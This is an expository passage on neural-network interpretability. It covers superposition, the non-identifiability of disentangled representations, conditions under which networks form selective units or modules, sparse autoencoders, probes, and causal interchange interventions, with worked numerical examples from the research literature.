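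Since 2025, some of this work has moved from activations to weights. In the pentagon, the product WᵀW has an entry of 0.447 from each feature to its neighbours, although the task relates no feature to any other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study such connections, which exist only because features share space. They consider them a central problem for describing a model's circuits in general, rather than explaining its behaviour on one example. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the toy model as a test with a known answer. The right decomposition has one component per feature, containing only that feature's column of W, because removing the other columns hardly affects the output when their features are inactive. On this approach, the separable parts of a network are pieces of its weights and need not correspond to units.

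It is uncertain how far the toy results apply to large models. Elhage and colleagues report that units in large language models rarely correspond to clean features. Superposition predicts this, but so do the other explanations. The researchers chose the toy model's features and could count them, whereas a language model's features first have to be found, and there is no settled definition of a feature. The researchers had in mind a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a unit. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also assumes that a network with enough room naturally gives each variable its own unit, which is part of what the hypothesis is supposed to explain.

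### What unlabelled data cannot determine

When a network learns without labels, the data may not determine which variables it should separate. Suppose a collection of pictures shows rectangles, and let w and h be the logarithms of a rectangle's width and height, measured from their averages. If w and h vary independently with the same normal distribution, then so do (w + h)/√2, which measures size, and (w − h)/√2, which measures shape. Pictures generated by choosing width and height would therefore be statistically identical to pictures generated by choosing size and shape. Both pairs of variables make sense to people, but each variable in one pair is a mixture of the two in the other.

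Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a general form of this result. A representation is disentangled if a change in one underlying factor changes only one entry in the code. Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, and the proof constructs a rival set of factors:

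1. Replace each factor's value with the proportion of values that lie below it, which gives numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each of these numbers into the corresponding value of a normal distribution.
3. Rotate the result so that every new value depends on every old one. The values remain independent and normally distributed.
4. Reverse the first two steps to restore the original distribution.

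If two factors are already spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second step turns the values 0.9 and 0.5 into 1.28 and 0. A 45° rotation makes both values 0.91, and converting back makes both 0.82. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones and can generate the same data. A code that disentangles the old factors therefore mixes the new ones, and no method can identify the right set from the data alone.

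The researchers also tested six methods intended to find disentangled codes. All were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it. They trained each method on seven data sets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts, for a total of 12,600 networks. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest.

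Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise a good network without labels. Settings that scored well on one data set did at least as well as a random choice on another 59.3% of the time when the measure of disentanglement stayed the same, and 54.9% of the time when the measure changed too. Higher scores also did not reliably allow a later classifier to learn from fewer examples, though they caution that this might change with methods that produce disentangled codes more consistently.

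Labels can remove some of the ambiguity, since a network trained to output a rectangle's area needs to represent its size. But they don't determine which hidden units represent the size, because a linear layer can still rotate the representation.

Assumptions about the data can also help. If w and h had uniform distributions instead of normal ones, size and shape would no longer be independent, because a rectangle of the greatest possible size must have the greatest width and the greatest height, which fixes its shape. A method that assumes independent factors and allows only linear mixtures could then identify width and height as the original pair. The theorem's rival factors would still exist, but only a nonlinear transformation of width and height would produce them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem doesn't account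 for the structure real data may have, and that this structure may lead some models to converge naturally on the true factors.

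## When trained networks do form selective units or separate modules

Many codes satisfy the training objective equally well, so other conditions determine whether a variable gets its own unit or a task gets its own group of units. Among these conditions, researchers have varied how many things a network must represent at once, the order in which it learns, its wiring, and any added penalties on its activations or connections.

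### Holding several items at once

A distributed code can represent one item unambiguously but fail when two items are active together, because a different pair may produce the same blend. In the same way, the sum of two tensor-coded sentences can also be the sum of two others. Christoph von der Malsburg described this problem in 1986, and psychologists call it the superposition catastrophe. Representing each item with its own unit would avoid it.

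Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested whether training would produce that solution. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), they trained a recurrent network to hold several words over the same units. Some units came to respond selectively to single letters or single words, and more did so when the network had to hold more words at once. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues examined whether such a network could also recall words outside its training set.

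The network had 30 input units, 200 hidden units and 30 output units, plus one extra input unit and one extra output unit to mark the end of a list. Each word combined one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten final consonants, which allowed 1,000 possible words. The network received up to nine words in succession and then had to repeat them in order. Bowers and colleagues used a vocabulary of either 30 or 300 words, and trained the network either on lists or on one word at a time.

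| Training | Trials | Recall of new words | Selective units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, vocabulary of 30 | 1 million | 81% | None |
| Single words, vocabulary of 300 | 1 million | 100% | None |
| Lists, vocabulary of 30 | 3 million | Very poor | None |
| Lists, vocabulary of 300 | 15 million | Nearly as good as for familiar words | Many |

A unit's selectivity for a letter was its lowest activation for any word with the letter minus its highest activation for any word without it. A score of 1 means the unit is fully on for every word with the letter and fully off for all the others. In the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary, 14 of the 30 letters had a unit that scored above 0.5. Five repetitions gave an average of 12.4 such units, and the other three kinds of training again produced none.

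Bowers and colleagues attribute the difference to how well guessing works. With 30 words, few lists of familiar words fit a given blend, so the network can output the likeliest one. As a result, it turns new words into familiar ones. With 300 words, too many lists fit the same blend for guessing to work, so the network has to keep the letters separate.

The list training with 300 words also took the longest, so the selective units might have come from long training or a hard task. To check, the researchers trained networks on single words with fewer and fewer hidden units. The smallest had ten and needed 10 million trials, but it developed no selective units. They also reran three earlier models of list memory. The two that could recall new syllables had 18 and 12 units above 0.5, and the one that failed on new letters had none.

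This is good evidence that having to hold many items at once can produce selective units, because the same architecture learned them under only one kind of training. It is weaker evidence that training discovers variables, because the designers had already given every letter its own input unit and its own output unit, and the hidden layer only had to keep the letters apart. The networks trained on single words recalled new words without selective units, so generalisation does not require them.

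Bowers and colleagues then removed the selective units one at a time and tested the network on single words. Removing a unit that was active for a particular letter caused errors on about 25% of the words with that letter and on almost none of the others. But the effect of removing a unit had little to do with its selectivity:

| Unit removed | Selectivity | Errors on words with the letter |
|---|---|---|
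| One unit for *i* | 0.42 | 100% |
| Another unit for *i* | 0.99 | 0% |
| The only unit for *x* | 0.86 | 0% |

The network's most selective unit was thus dispensable in this test. The other *i* unit may have compensated for its loss, but *x* had only one unit, and Bowers and colleagues suspect that the network also had a distributed code for *x*. The test may understate the units' importance, because the network learned them for holding several words, but the researchers tested it on only one.

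This work is part of a longer dispute over whether psychological models should use one unit per letter or word. In 2000, David Plaut and James McClelland replied to the case for local codes. According to Bowers and colleagues, they argued that a PDP model learns its representations, whereas the designer of a local model stipulates them. Bowers and colleagues turned this into a test, reasoning that if local codes emerge in a network that succeeds at a task, those codes must have some computational advantage in that task. By the same standard, distributed codes had the advantage in the other conditions.

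Selective units are one of several ways a network could remember a list. Bowers and colleagues mention models that store each item in the weights, or that link it to a unit for its position, so that only one item is active at a time. A network could also alternate rapidly between two patterns. Tensor products are another solution. Zhang and McCoy's tensor-product formula closely fitted recurrent networks that held six symbols at once, but that fit doesn't show whether the individual units were selective.

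### Saving activity

Penalising activity can also favour units that each represent a single variable, depending on which combinations of the variables' values occur. *Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence* develops a theory of this for layers that have nonnegative activations and use as little energy as possible.

The crop network from the previous section shows why the combinations matter. Suppose temperature t and rainfall r each range from 0 to 1, and energy is the average sum of the squared activations. We can compare a code that gives each variable its own unit with one that rotates the layer by 45° and adds to each unit the smallest constant that keeps its activation nonnegative.

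Suppose first that the four extreme combinations occur equally often: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The unit for (t − r)/√2 would fall to −0.71 in cold, wet weather, so it needs an added constant of 0.71. The constant brings the unit to zero for that combination but raises its energy use for the other three. On average, the separate code uses 1 unit of energy and the rotated code uses 1.5.

Now suppose that an extreme value of one variable always comes with a middling value of the other, so that the four combinations are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The sum t + r is then at least 0.5, and the difference t − r is at least −0.5, so the rotated units need smaller constants, and the unit for the sum can even subtract a constant. The rotated code now uses 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the separate code.

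Temperature and rainfall are uncorrelated in both cases, but in only one does the range of one variable depend on the value of the other. An optimal code can therefore mix two variables that a person would call unrelated, because one combination of their extreme values is missing from the data. This theoretical result covers linear and partly nonlinear settings. It identifies a pressure but doesn't show how strong that pressure is in a large trained network.

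Whether units specialise can also depend on the task. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (2024) addresses conflicting findings about neurons in the brain, some of which seem to specialise in a subset of the variables their region represents while others do not. It reports that units in artificial networks come to specialise in this way when the right response depends on context, as it would if colour mattered in one situation and movement in another.

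### Learning one thing after another

Training normally presents all the cases in a mixed order. When a network instead learns one set of facts after another, it can rapidly forget the first set, which is called catastrophic interference. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with simple addition. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, their network first learned the 17 sums of two digits that include a 1, then the 17 that include a 2. Within five trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten trials and zero by the fifteenth. By contrast, people who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first one gradually.

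A network that gives wrong answers may still retain some of its old knowledge. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that seems to have forgotten everything can often relearn it very quickly, much as Hinton's damaged spelling network recovered. Later studies found cases in which more of the knowledge was lost.

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, blamed catastrophic forgetting on the overlap between hidden patterns. He measured overlap by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. For (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4, or 0.3.

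To reduce it, he added a step to back-propagation that he called activation sharpening:

1. For each input, find the k most active hidden units.
2. Raise each of them by 20% of its distance from 1, and lower every other hidden unit by 20% of its activation. An activation of 0.7 would rise to 0.76, and one of 0.5 would fall to 0.4.
3. Treat the differences as errors and adjust the weights into the hidden layer to reduce them.
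4. Carry out an ordinary step of back-propagation.

Sharpening protects old knowledge because a weight changes in proportion to the activation of the unit that feeds into it. If a new fact leaves most hidden units near zero, their outgoing weights hardly change, and the network retains the old facts that depend on those units.

French trained a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units on eleven associations and then on a twelfth. He then counted the training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven.

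| Hidden units sharpened | Average cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| None | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

He stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the larger averages may be too low. Sharpening two units worked best, which agrees with his suggested rule of choosing the smallest k that gives every association its own set of k units. Eight hidden units are too few to give each of the eleven associations its own unit, but they form 28 pairs. A code that used few units per association but shared them between associations therefore did better than one that pushed each association towards a single unit.

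French expected sharpening to harm generalisation but did not measure the loss. In a later review, he says that sparse codes do harm generalisation, although reducing overlap need not bring a network close to one unit per item. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes another of his methods, which used a separate network to push hidden patterns apart. The patterns became well separated but stayed distributed, and forgetting fell significantly.

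Ordinary training on new facts doesn't push a network towards separation, even though separation would have preserved the old facts. The gradient depends only on the current training cases, so damage to earlier knowledge has no influence on it. French's methods add the push towards separation by hand. In a study he reviews, McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular subject, and later learning then caused no catastrophic interference. The pretraining had reduced the overlap between hidden patterns, which comes closer to separation without a designer.

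### Dividing the network in advance

Two tasks that a network learns together can also interfere with each other. A hidden unit that feeds the outputs for both tasks receives the sum of their error signals. If one signal would raise the unit's activation and the other would lower it, the signals partly cancel. Dividing the hidden units between the tasks removes the conflict but leaves each task with fewer units.

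Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, studied this trade-off in networks that had to name one of nine shapes and report which of nine positions it was in. In some networks every hidden unit fed all the outputs, while in others one group of hidden units fed only the shape outputs and a second group fed only the position outputs. The split networks formed more efficient representations only if both groups had enough units. O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990), in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, add that the proportion between the groups also had to be right.

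Shape needs more units than position. In these images, a network with no hidden layer can compute the position, because it doesn't need to combine inputs. Rueckl and colleagues' results show that a good division can help, but not that gradient descent would produce one, because they created the groups themselves by leaving out connections.

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto let training do more of the work. Their approach uses several separate networks, called experts, and a gating network that decides how much each expert contributes. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, give the version described here. The output is a weighted average of the experts' outputs:

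y = Σᵢ gᵢ·yᵢ

The gate's weights gᵢ are positive and add up to 1. If the correct output is y\*, training computes each expert's share of the credit as

hᵢ = gᵢ·e^(−‖y\* − yᵢ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σⱼ gⱼ·e^(−‖y\* − yⱼ‖²/2σⱼ²)

Here ‖y\* − yᵢ‖² is the squared error of expert i, and σᵢ controls how sharply its share falls as that error grows. Each expert learns from its own error in proportion to hᵢ, and the gate's weights move towards the shares.

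Suppose two experts each start with a gate weight of 0.5, their squared errors on some case are 0.2 and 2, and both values of σ are 1. The shares are then 0.71 and 0.29. The better expert learns more from the case, and the gate gives it more weight on the next similar case, so its share grows. A small initial advantage can therefore grow until one expert handles nearly all cases of that kind. Ordinary back-propagation in a single network has no such competition.

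Jacobs and Jordan applied this to the shape-and-position task with three experts, which had 36, 18 and no hidden units. The expert without hidden units always learned the position task, and one of the larger experts learned the shape task. They also trained six experts to move a simulated robot arm carrying various loads. The modular network learned faster than a single network, and different experts came to handle light, medium and heavy loads.

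The designers had already built the separate experts, and in the vision experiment they also gave the gate the current task as an input. That experiment shows that competition can match tasks to suitable modules. The robot arm is a stronger test of whether training can find a useful grouping, because the gate received the identity of each load but not its mass, so the three weight categories had to be learned. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues report in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* that their procedure divided a vowel-recognition task into subtasks that very simple experts could solve.

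Many large language models now use a descendant of this design, known as a mixture of experts. Typically, a small router sends each piece of text to a few of the many experts in a layer. The router uses the model's own activations instead of a task label, and designers usually add a training penalty that spreads the work fairly evenly. Each expert is a module by design because it has its own weights, but it may not specialize in anything a person would name, such as chemistry or French. The experiments with labelled tasks are poor evidence that it would.

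### Evolving modules

In two well-known studies, researchers started with networks that had no fixed division and looked for conditions under which modules would appear. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) repeatedly changed the goal, while Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson (2013) penalized connections. Both groups obtained more modular networks.

Changing goals can favour modules if the goals share parts. Suppose a network must sometimes detect whether there are objects on both the left and the right, and at other times whether there is an object on at least one side. A network with a separate detector for each side can switch goals by changing only the final step. If the detectors are mixed together, the network may have to change much more. The LessWrong post *regularization causes modularity causes generalization* notes that both studies found that modular networks adapted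 faster.

A penalty on each connection favours representing variables in separate units, even if the goal never changes. The crop network with one unit per variable needs four connections, two into the hidden layer and two out of it. The rotated version needs six, because both variables feed both hidden units. Weight decay penalizes both versions equally, but a penalty on each connection is lower for the unrotated one.

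In *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, Bullinaria (2001) evolved networks to perform the shape-and-position task and showed that the advantage Rueckl and colleagues had found could cause modular wiring to evolve.

Two studies, one by Kashtan and Alon and one by Clune and colleagues, used evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the more successful ones. Such a search can add or delete a connection in one step and can use any score, including the number of connections. Gradient descent makes small changes to existing weights, and a simple count of connections gives it no gradient to follow. The studies therefore show which conditions favor modular networks, but not that gradient descent would find those networks under the same conditions. The LessWrong post's author goes further and suspects that the language model GPT-3 is fairly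 modular, but labels the post exploratory.

### Looking for modules after ordinary training

Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for modules in networks that nobody had tried to make modular. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), they treated the units as points joined by lines whose strength depended on the weights. An algorithm then divided each network into four clusters so as to keep the strong connections inside them. The quality of a division is its n-cut:

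n-cut = Σᵢ (connection strength leaving cluster i) / (total connection strength of the units in cluster i)

A lower n-cut means a cleaner division. If a quarter of each cluster's connection strength leads outside the cluster, the n-cut for four clusters is 1. If the four clusters were the same size and connection strength did not depend on the clusters, about three-quarters would lead outside and the n-cut would be about 3.

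A few strong weights can form clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network 320 times and clustered every shuffled version. Pruned networks, which had many of their weights removed, often had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffled versions. If the weights were arranged at random, that would happen in about one network in 321. But the researchers still described the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

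Their later paper, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), covered more kinds of image classifier. Trained networks were typically more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more clusterable than networks with the same weights shuffled. The researchers also tried to make networks more clusterable by adding a clusterability term to the training objective and by starting training from weights that already formed clusters.

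Ordinary gradient descent thus tends somewhat to concentrate connections within groups of units, at least in image classifiers. This clustering is only part of what makes a module, because a densely connected cluster may not do one identifiable job. A network could also use a separate set of weights for one job without those weights forming a cluster.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Róbert Csordás and colleagues started with a function and looked for the weights it needs. They learned a mask over a trained network's weights that keeps those weights and switches off the rest. They then compared masks to test whether two functions use different weights, and whether the same function uses the same weights wherever it occurs.

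Suppose a network can add a pair of numbers shown on either the left or the right of its input. It might use one group of weights for both sides, or it might have learned to add twice, with a separate group for each side. In the second case, someone who studied only the left-hand inputs could describe a perfectly good adding module, but changing that module would not affect sums on the right. The family-tree network has a similar duplication in its representations, because Colin as person 1 and Colin as person 2 depend on different weights. A clean variable must carry the same quantity in every context, so in the adding network it would have to pass tests on both left-hand and right-hand inputs.

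### The same output from different representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley suspect that networks trained by gradient descent often fail to reuse functions. They propose that conventional training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". The representation is fractured if the network splits what should be one function into several redundant pieces, and entangled if those pieces also influence behaviours that should be independent of them. The optimism in the title is the belief that representations improve as models get larger.

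Their argument rests on networks that produce the same outputs but differ greatly inside. For example, one version of the crop network could have a single temperature unit, while another has two, one for dry places and one for wet places. Both versions make the same predictions for every input, so no test of accuracy can distinguish them. But raising the activation of the single temperature unit by 1 changes the predictions for all places, while raising that of the dry-place unit changes them only for dry places.

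*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the point more formally. Many representations are equivalent when judged only by the network's outputs, but fewer are equivalent if they must also respond alike to interventions. A fractured representation can match an unfractured one in its outputs but not in its responses to interventions. On this account, the hypothesis is about what a network would do after a change to its internal state, so good scores on ordinary tests are not evidence against it.

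A pair of networks with identical outputs proves that training can settle on a worse-organised solution than the best one available, but not how often this happens in large models. Two results from earlier sections count against a general rule. Hinton's family-tree network used the same generation unit for both families, which is the opposite of fracture, although its six units left little room for duplicates. McCoy and colleagues found that language models build "scientist" as a subject from the same pieces as "scientist" in other roles. Neither result rules out fracture elsewhere in the same networks.

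### Forcing most weights to zero

A constraint similar to the connection penalty that worked in evolution can be used with gradient descent. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights had to be exactly zero. With so few connections, a unit cannot combine many inputs or influence many later units.

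The researchers compared these models with ordinary dense ones on a set of simple tasks. For each task, they removed parts of the model until only a circuit remained, made up of the parts needed for the task. At comparable pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance on the task, so the model depended on it. Sparser weights also led to sparser activations in the residual stream. Elsewhere in the model, the training method enforces mild activation sparsity.

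The follow-up study *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. The comparison included a sparse and a dense model trained on the same simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model.

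This is the most direct evidence that a training pressure can make gradient descent separate the parts of a language model, since the researchers changed the pressure and measured circuits that the model demonstrably used. But making the parts readable has drawbacks. The follow-up study reports only that such models retain "some" language modelling capability. Comparing models at equal loss also hides the fact that a sparse model may need to be larger or train for longer than a dense one to reach that loss.

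Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two kinds of model. They trained a sparse model together with an existing dense one, and added linear maps, called bridges, that convert each model's activations into the other's. Layers from both models can then run in a single sequence. A researcher could use this to study a dense model through its sparse counterpart, but the dense model's own weights stay as mixed as before.

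### How far each pressure goes

The pressures differ most in how much of the division people supplied. In Rueckl and colleagues' networks, people supplied all of it. In the competing experts, they supplied the separate networks but did not always decide which one handled what. Bowers and colleagues left the hidden layer free but gave every letter its own unit in the input and output layers. Gao and colleagues limited how many connections could be nonzero and, more mildly, how many activations, but left training to determine which ones. Their result is therefore better evidence of how training itself divides up a network, although it comes from small models and simple tasks.

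There is much weaker evidence that networks form selective units or modules under ordinary training with no added pressure. The clusters Filan and colleagues found are statistically significant but weak, and finding a cluster of weights doesn't show that it has a function of its own. The results on list memory and context-dependent tasks suggest that some tasks create such pressure themselves. Language models also have to keep many words available at once, but they store them at separate positions in the text and in far larger layers, so we can't assume that they respond as Bowers and colleagues' 200 hidden units did.

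## How to search a trained network for a variable, and how the search can fail

A cluster of strongly connected units may have no identifiable function, so researchers looking for a particular variable in a network usually start by defining the variable rather than examining the connections. They then check whether a layer's activations encode it, and change its value inside the network to see whether the output changes as it should. Either check can succeed on a network that doesn't have the variable.

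### Stating the variable

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains its method using the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y, remember the result and then add z. The hypothesis is that the network works the same way, so that part of its state carries the sum s = x + y.

The network might instead begin with x + z or y + z, or add all three numbers at once. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests these alternatives on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with numbers from 1 to 10. The paper checks each layer separately, because a layer near the input may hold three separate numbers while a later one holds only their total.

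*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives three conditions for saying that part of a network represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the network must use the information for the task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. For example, if the network answers 7 for 1 + 2 + 3, the part that normally holds x + y might have held 4 instead of 3, which would explain the wrong answer.

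A clean variable has to meet these conditions in every context. A state that carries x + y for small numbers but not for large ones would meet them only over a limited range.

### Probes and unused information

Researchers train a probe to predict the variable from a layer's activations, and a linear probe does this with a weighted sum. Suppose the adding network has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.6s − 0.8z  
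h₂ = 0.8s + 0.6z

The output is −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals s + z. Neither unit represents s by itself, but a linear probe can recover s exactly as 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂.

If we add a third hidden unit that holds x − y and has no outgoing connections, a probe can read x − y from the layer perfectly. It can also recover x by adding s to x − y and halving the result. But the network uses neither value, and changing the third unit's value doesn't change the answer. Geiger and colleagues make the same point formally with a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

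The probe may also calculate the variable instead of finding it in the network. If the input layer holds x, y and z as three numbers, a linear probe can output x + y by adding the first two. Its success shows that the layer contains enough information to calculate the sum, but the network may not have calculated it yet. A more powerful probe could calculate more complicated variables, or memorise the right answer for each input.

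Researchers have tried to correct for this by testing how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, or by penalising complex probes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) review these attempts and conclude that the debate over how powerful a probe should be was never settled. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the variable might be present in a form the probe cannot read.

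### Learning a dictionary of features

A probe needs examples labelled with the variable, so it can find only what a researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It assumes that a layer stores many features in superposition and that only a few are active at a time. It then tries to rebuild each activation vector a from a short list of active features f:

f = ReLU(W_enc·a + b_enc)  
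â = W_dec·f + b_dec

Training adjusts both matrices to reduce an objective such as

‖a − â‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, and the second penalises active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but usually makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer versions, called TopK, keep a fixed number of the largest features and set the others to zero.

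The columns of W_dec form a dictionary of feature directions, and f records how strongly each feature is present. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. *BehaviorBox* (2025) also uses a sparse autoencoder, but to look for fine-grained differences in performance between language models. Its input combines a representation of each word in context with the probabilities the models assign.

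*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The penalty can also favour combining features that do occur separately. Suppose "red" is the direction (1, 0), "square" is (0, 1), and a red square gives the activations (1, 1). A dictionary with only those two directions needs both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary that also has a "red square" direction, (0.71, 0.71), needs only that one, at strength 1.41. A larger dictionary can therefore reduce the penalty by giving common combinations their own entries, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

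In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes. Larger dictionaries contained some information that smaller ones had missed. But when the researchers trained a second autoencoder on a large dictionary's feature directions, many of the features split into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, could split into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". They concluded that no dictionary size gives the correct basic units.

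The results also depend on the dictionary's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. Only 30% of the features recurred across random starts. Dictionaries trained with the penalty above were more consistent than TopK dictionaries, even at the same level of sparsity. The low overlap could mean that the model has many more features than one dictionary can hold, so each run learns a different selection. This explanation is incomplete, because Leask and colleagues found that the features in a single dictionary were not basic units.

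Two dictionaries can reconstruct a layer equally well with different features, just as two rotated networks can compute the same output. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the features in the dictionary.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that, for known concepts, classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did not consistently outperform ordinary probes, even when data were scarce or labels were noisy. Sparse autoencoders can still help researchers find concepts that nobody has labelled, which probes can't do. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Peng and colleagues whose title recommends using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, "not to act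 on known concepts". Researchers still need to test whether the network uses a newly discovered feature.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

An interchange intervention directly tests whether the network uses a variable. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, copy part of the source's internal state into the base run, and let the base run continue. If the copied part encodes x + y, the network should answer as though only that sum had changed.

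With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the new answer should be 9 + 3, or 12. Geiger and colleagues give this example, but one pair isn't enough to tell which sum was swapped. Every source number is 3 higher than the corresponding base number, so swapping x + z or y + z would also give 12. A source of (4, 6, 8) would distinguish the three sums, because it should give 13 for x + y, 14 for x + z and 15 for y + z.

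In the two-unit network, the base gives hidden activations of −0.6 and 4.2, and the source (4, 5, 6) gives 0.6 and 10.8. Swapping either unit's activation fails because each unit depends on both s and z.

| What is swapped | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.6, 4.2 | 6 |
| Unit 1 | 0.6, 4.2 | 5.76 |
| Unit 2 | −0.6, 10.8 | 15.24 |
| The direction that carries x + y | 3, 9 | 12 |

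The last row swaps a direction instead of a unit. If u is a direction of length 1, the new state is

h′ = h_base + u·(u · (h_source − h_base))

Here u is (0.6, 0.8). The source and base differ by (1.2, 6.6), which is 6 along u. Adding 6 times u to the base gives (3, 9) and leaves z unchanged.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it because earlier searches had assumed that each variable had its own group of units. It works as follows:

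1. Choose an algorithm that might describe the network, a layer to test, and the number of dimensions to assign to each variable.
2. Run the network on base and source inputs, and rotate the layer's activations with a matrix R.
3. Copy the coordinates assigned to a variable from the source to the base, then undo the rotation and finish the base run.
4. Compare the network's output with the output the algorithm would give after the same swap.
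5. Use gradient descent to adjust R, without changing the network's weights, until the two outputs match as often as possible.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, the method can leave some dimensions unassigned, so the algorithm doesn't have to account for everything in the layer. The researcher originally had to choose how many dimensions each variable needed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made this choice part of the learning and applied the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model.

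Geiger and colleagues tested distributed alignment search on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. One possible algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Searches over groups of units reached at most 73% accuracy with this algorithm, where guessing gives about 50%. Distributed alignment search reached 100% in the first hidden layer, so the layer did hold the two comparisons, but in directions that combine units rather than in separate groups of units.

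### When a perfect score is misleading

Distributed alignment search can give a perfect score for a variable the network hasn't calculated. Suppose the adding network's input layer holds x, y and z as three numbers. Rotating that layer gives one coordinate proportional to x + y, another proportional to x − y, and a third equal to z. Replacing the first coordinate with its value from an input where x + y = 9 changes (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3), and the network answers 12. The score is perfect, even though the network has not yet added anything, because the rest of the network uses x and y only through their sum.

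Geiger and colleagues checked for this by trying to split each variable they found into simpler parts. For the object pairs, they could not recover the identity of the first object from the variable for "these two match", so the network had computed whether the objects matched. They got a different result from a language model they had trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, such as whether "a man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car". A variable for whether the first word implies the second scored 100%, but it could be split almost perfectly into codes for the two words. The model had stored the two words separately, and later layers could compute the relation from them.

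The main objection to the whole method concerns the map from the network's state to the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, but the general theory allows any reversible map. In their 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions, if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any network can be matched to any algorithm that solves the same task. The theorem assumes that:

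- the possible inputs can be listed, though the list may be infinite
- every input produces a different state in every layer
- some state in every layer can produce each possible output
- the layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order
- the network performs the task correctly

The adding network shows why this is possible. If x, y and z are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs. Suppose a hidden layer gives each input a different pattern, in no recognisable order. A sufficiently complicated map can work like a table that lists x + y for each pattern. After a swap, the map can look up a pattern that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. Interchange accuracy is then perfect, even though the value of x + y came from the table. A table for x + z would score just as well.

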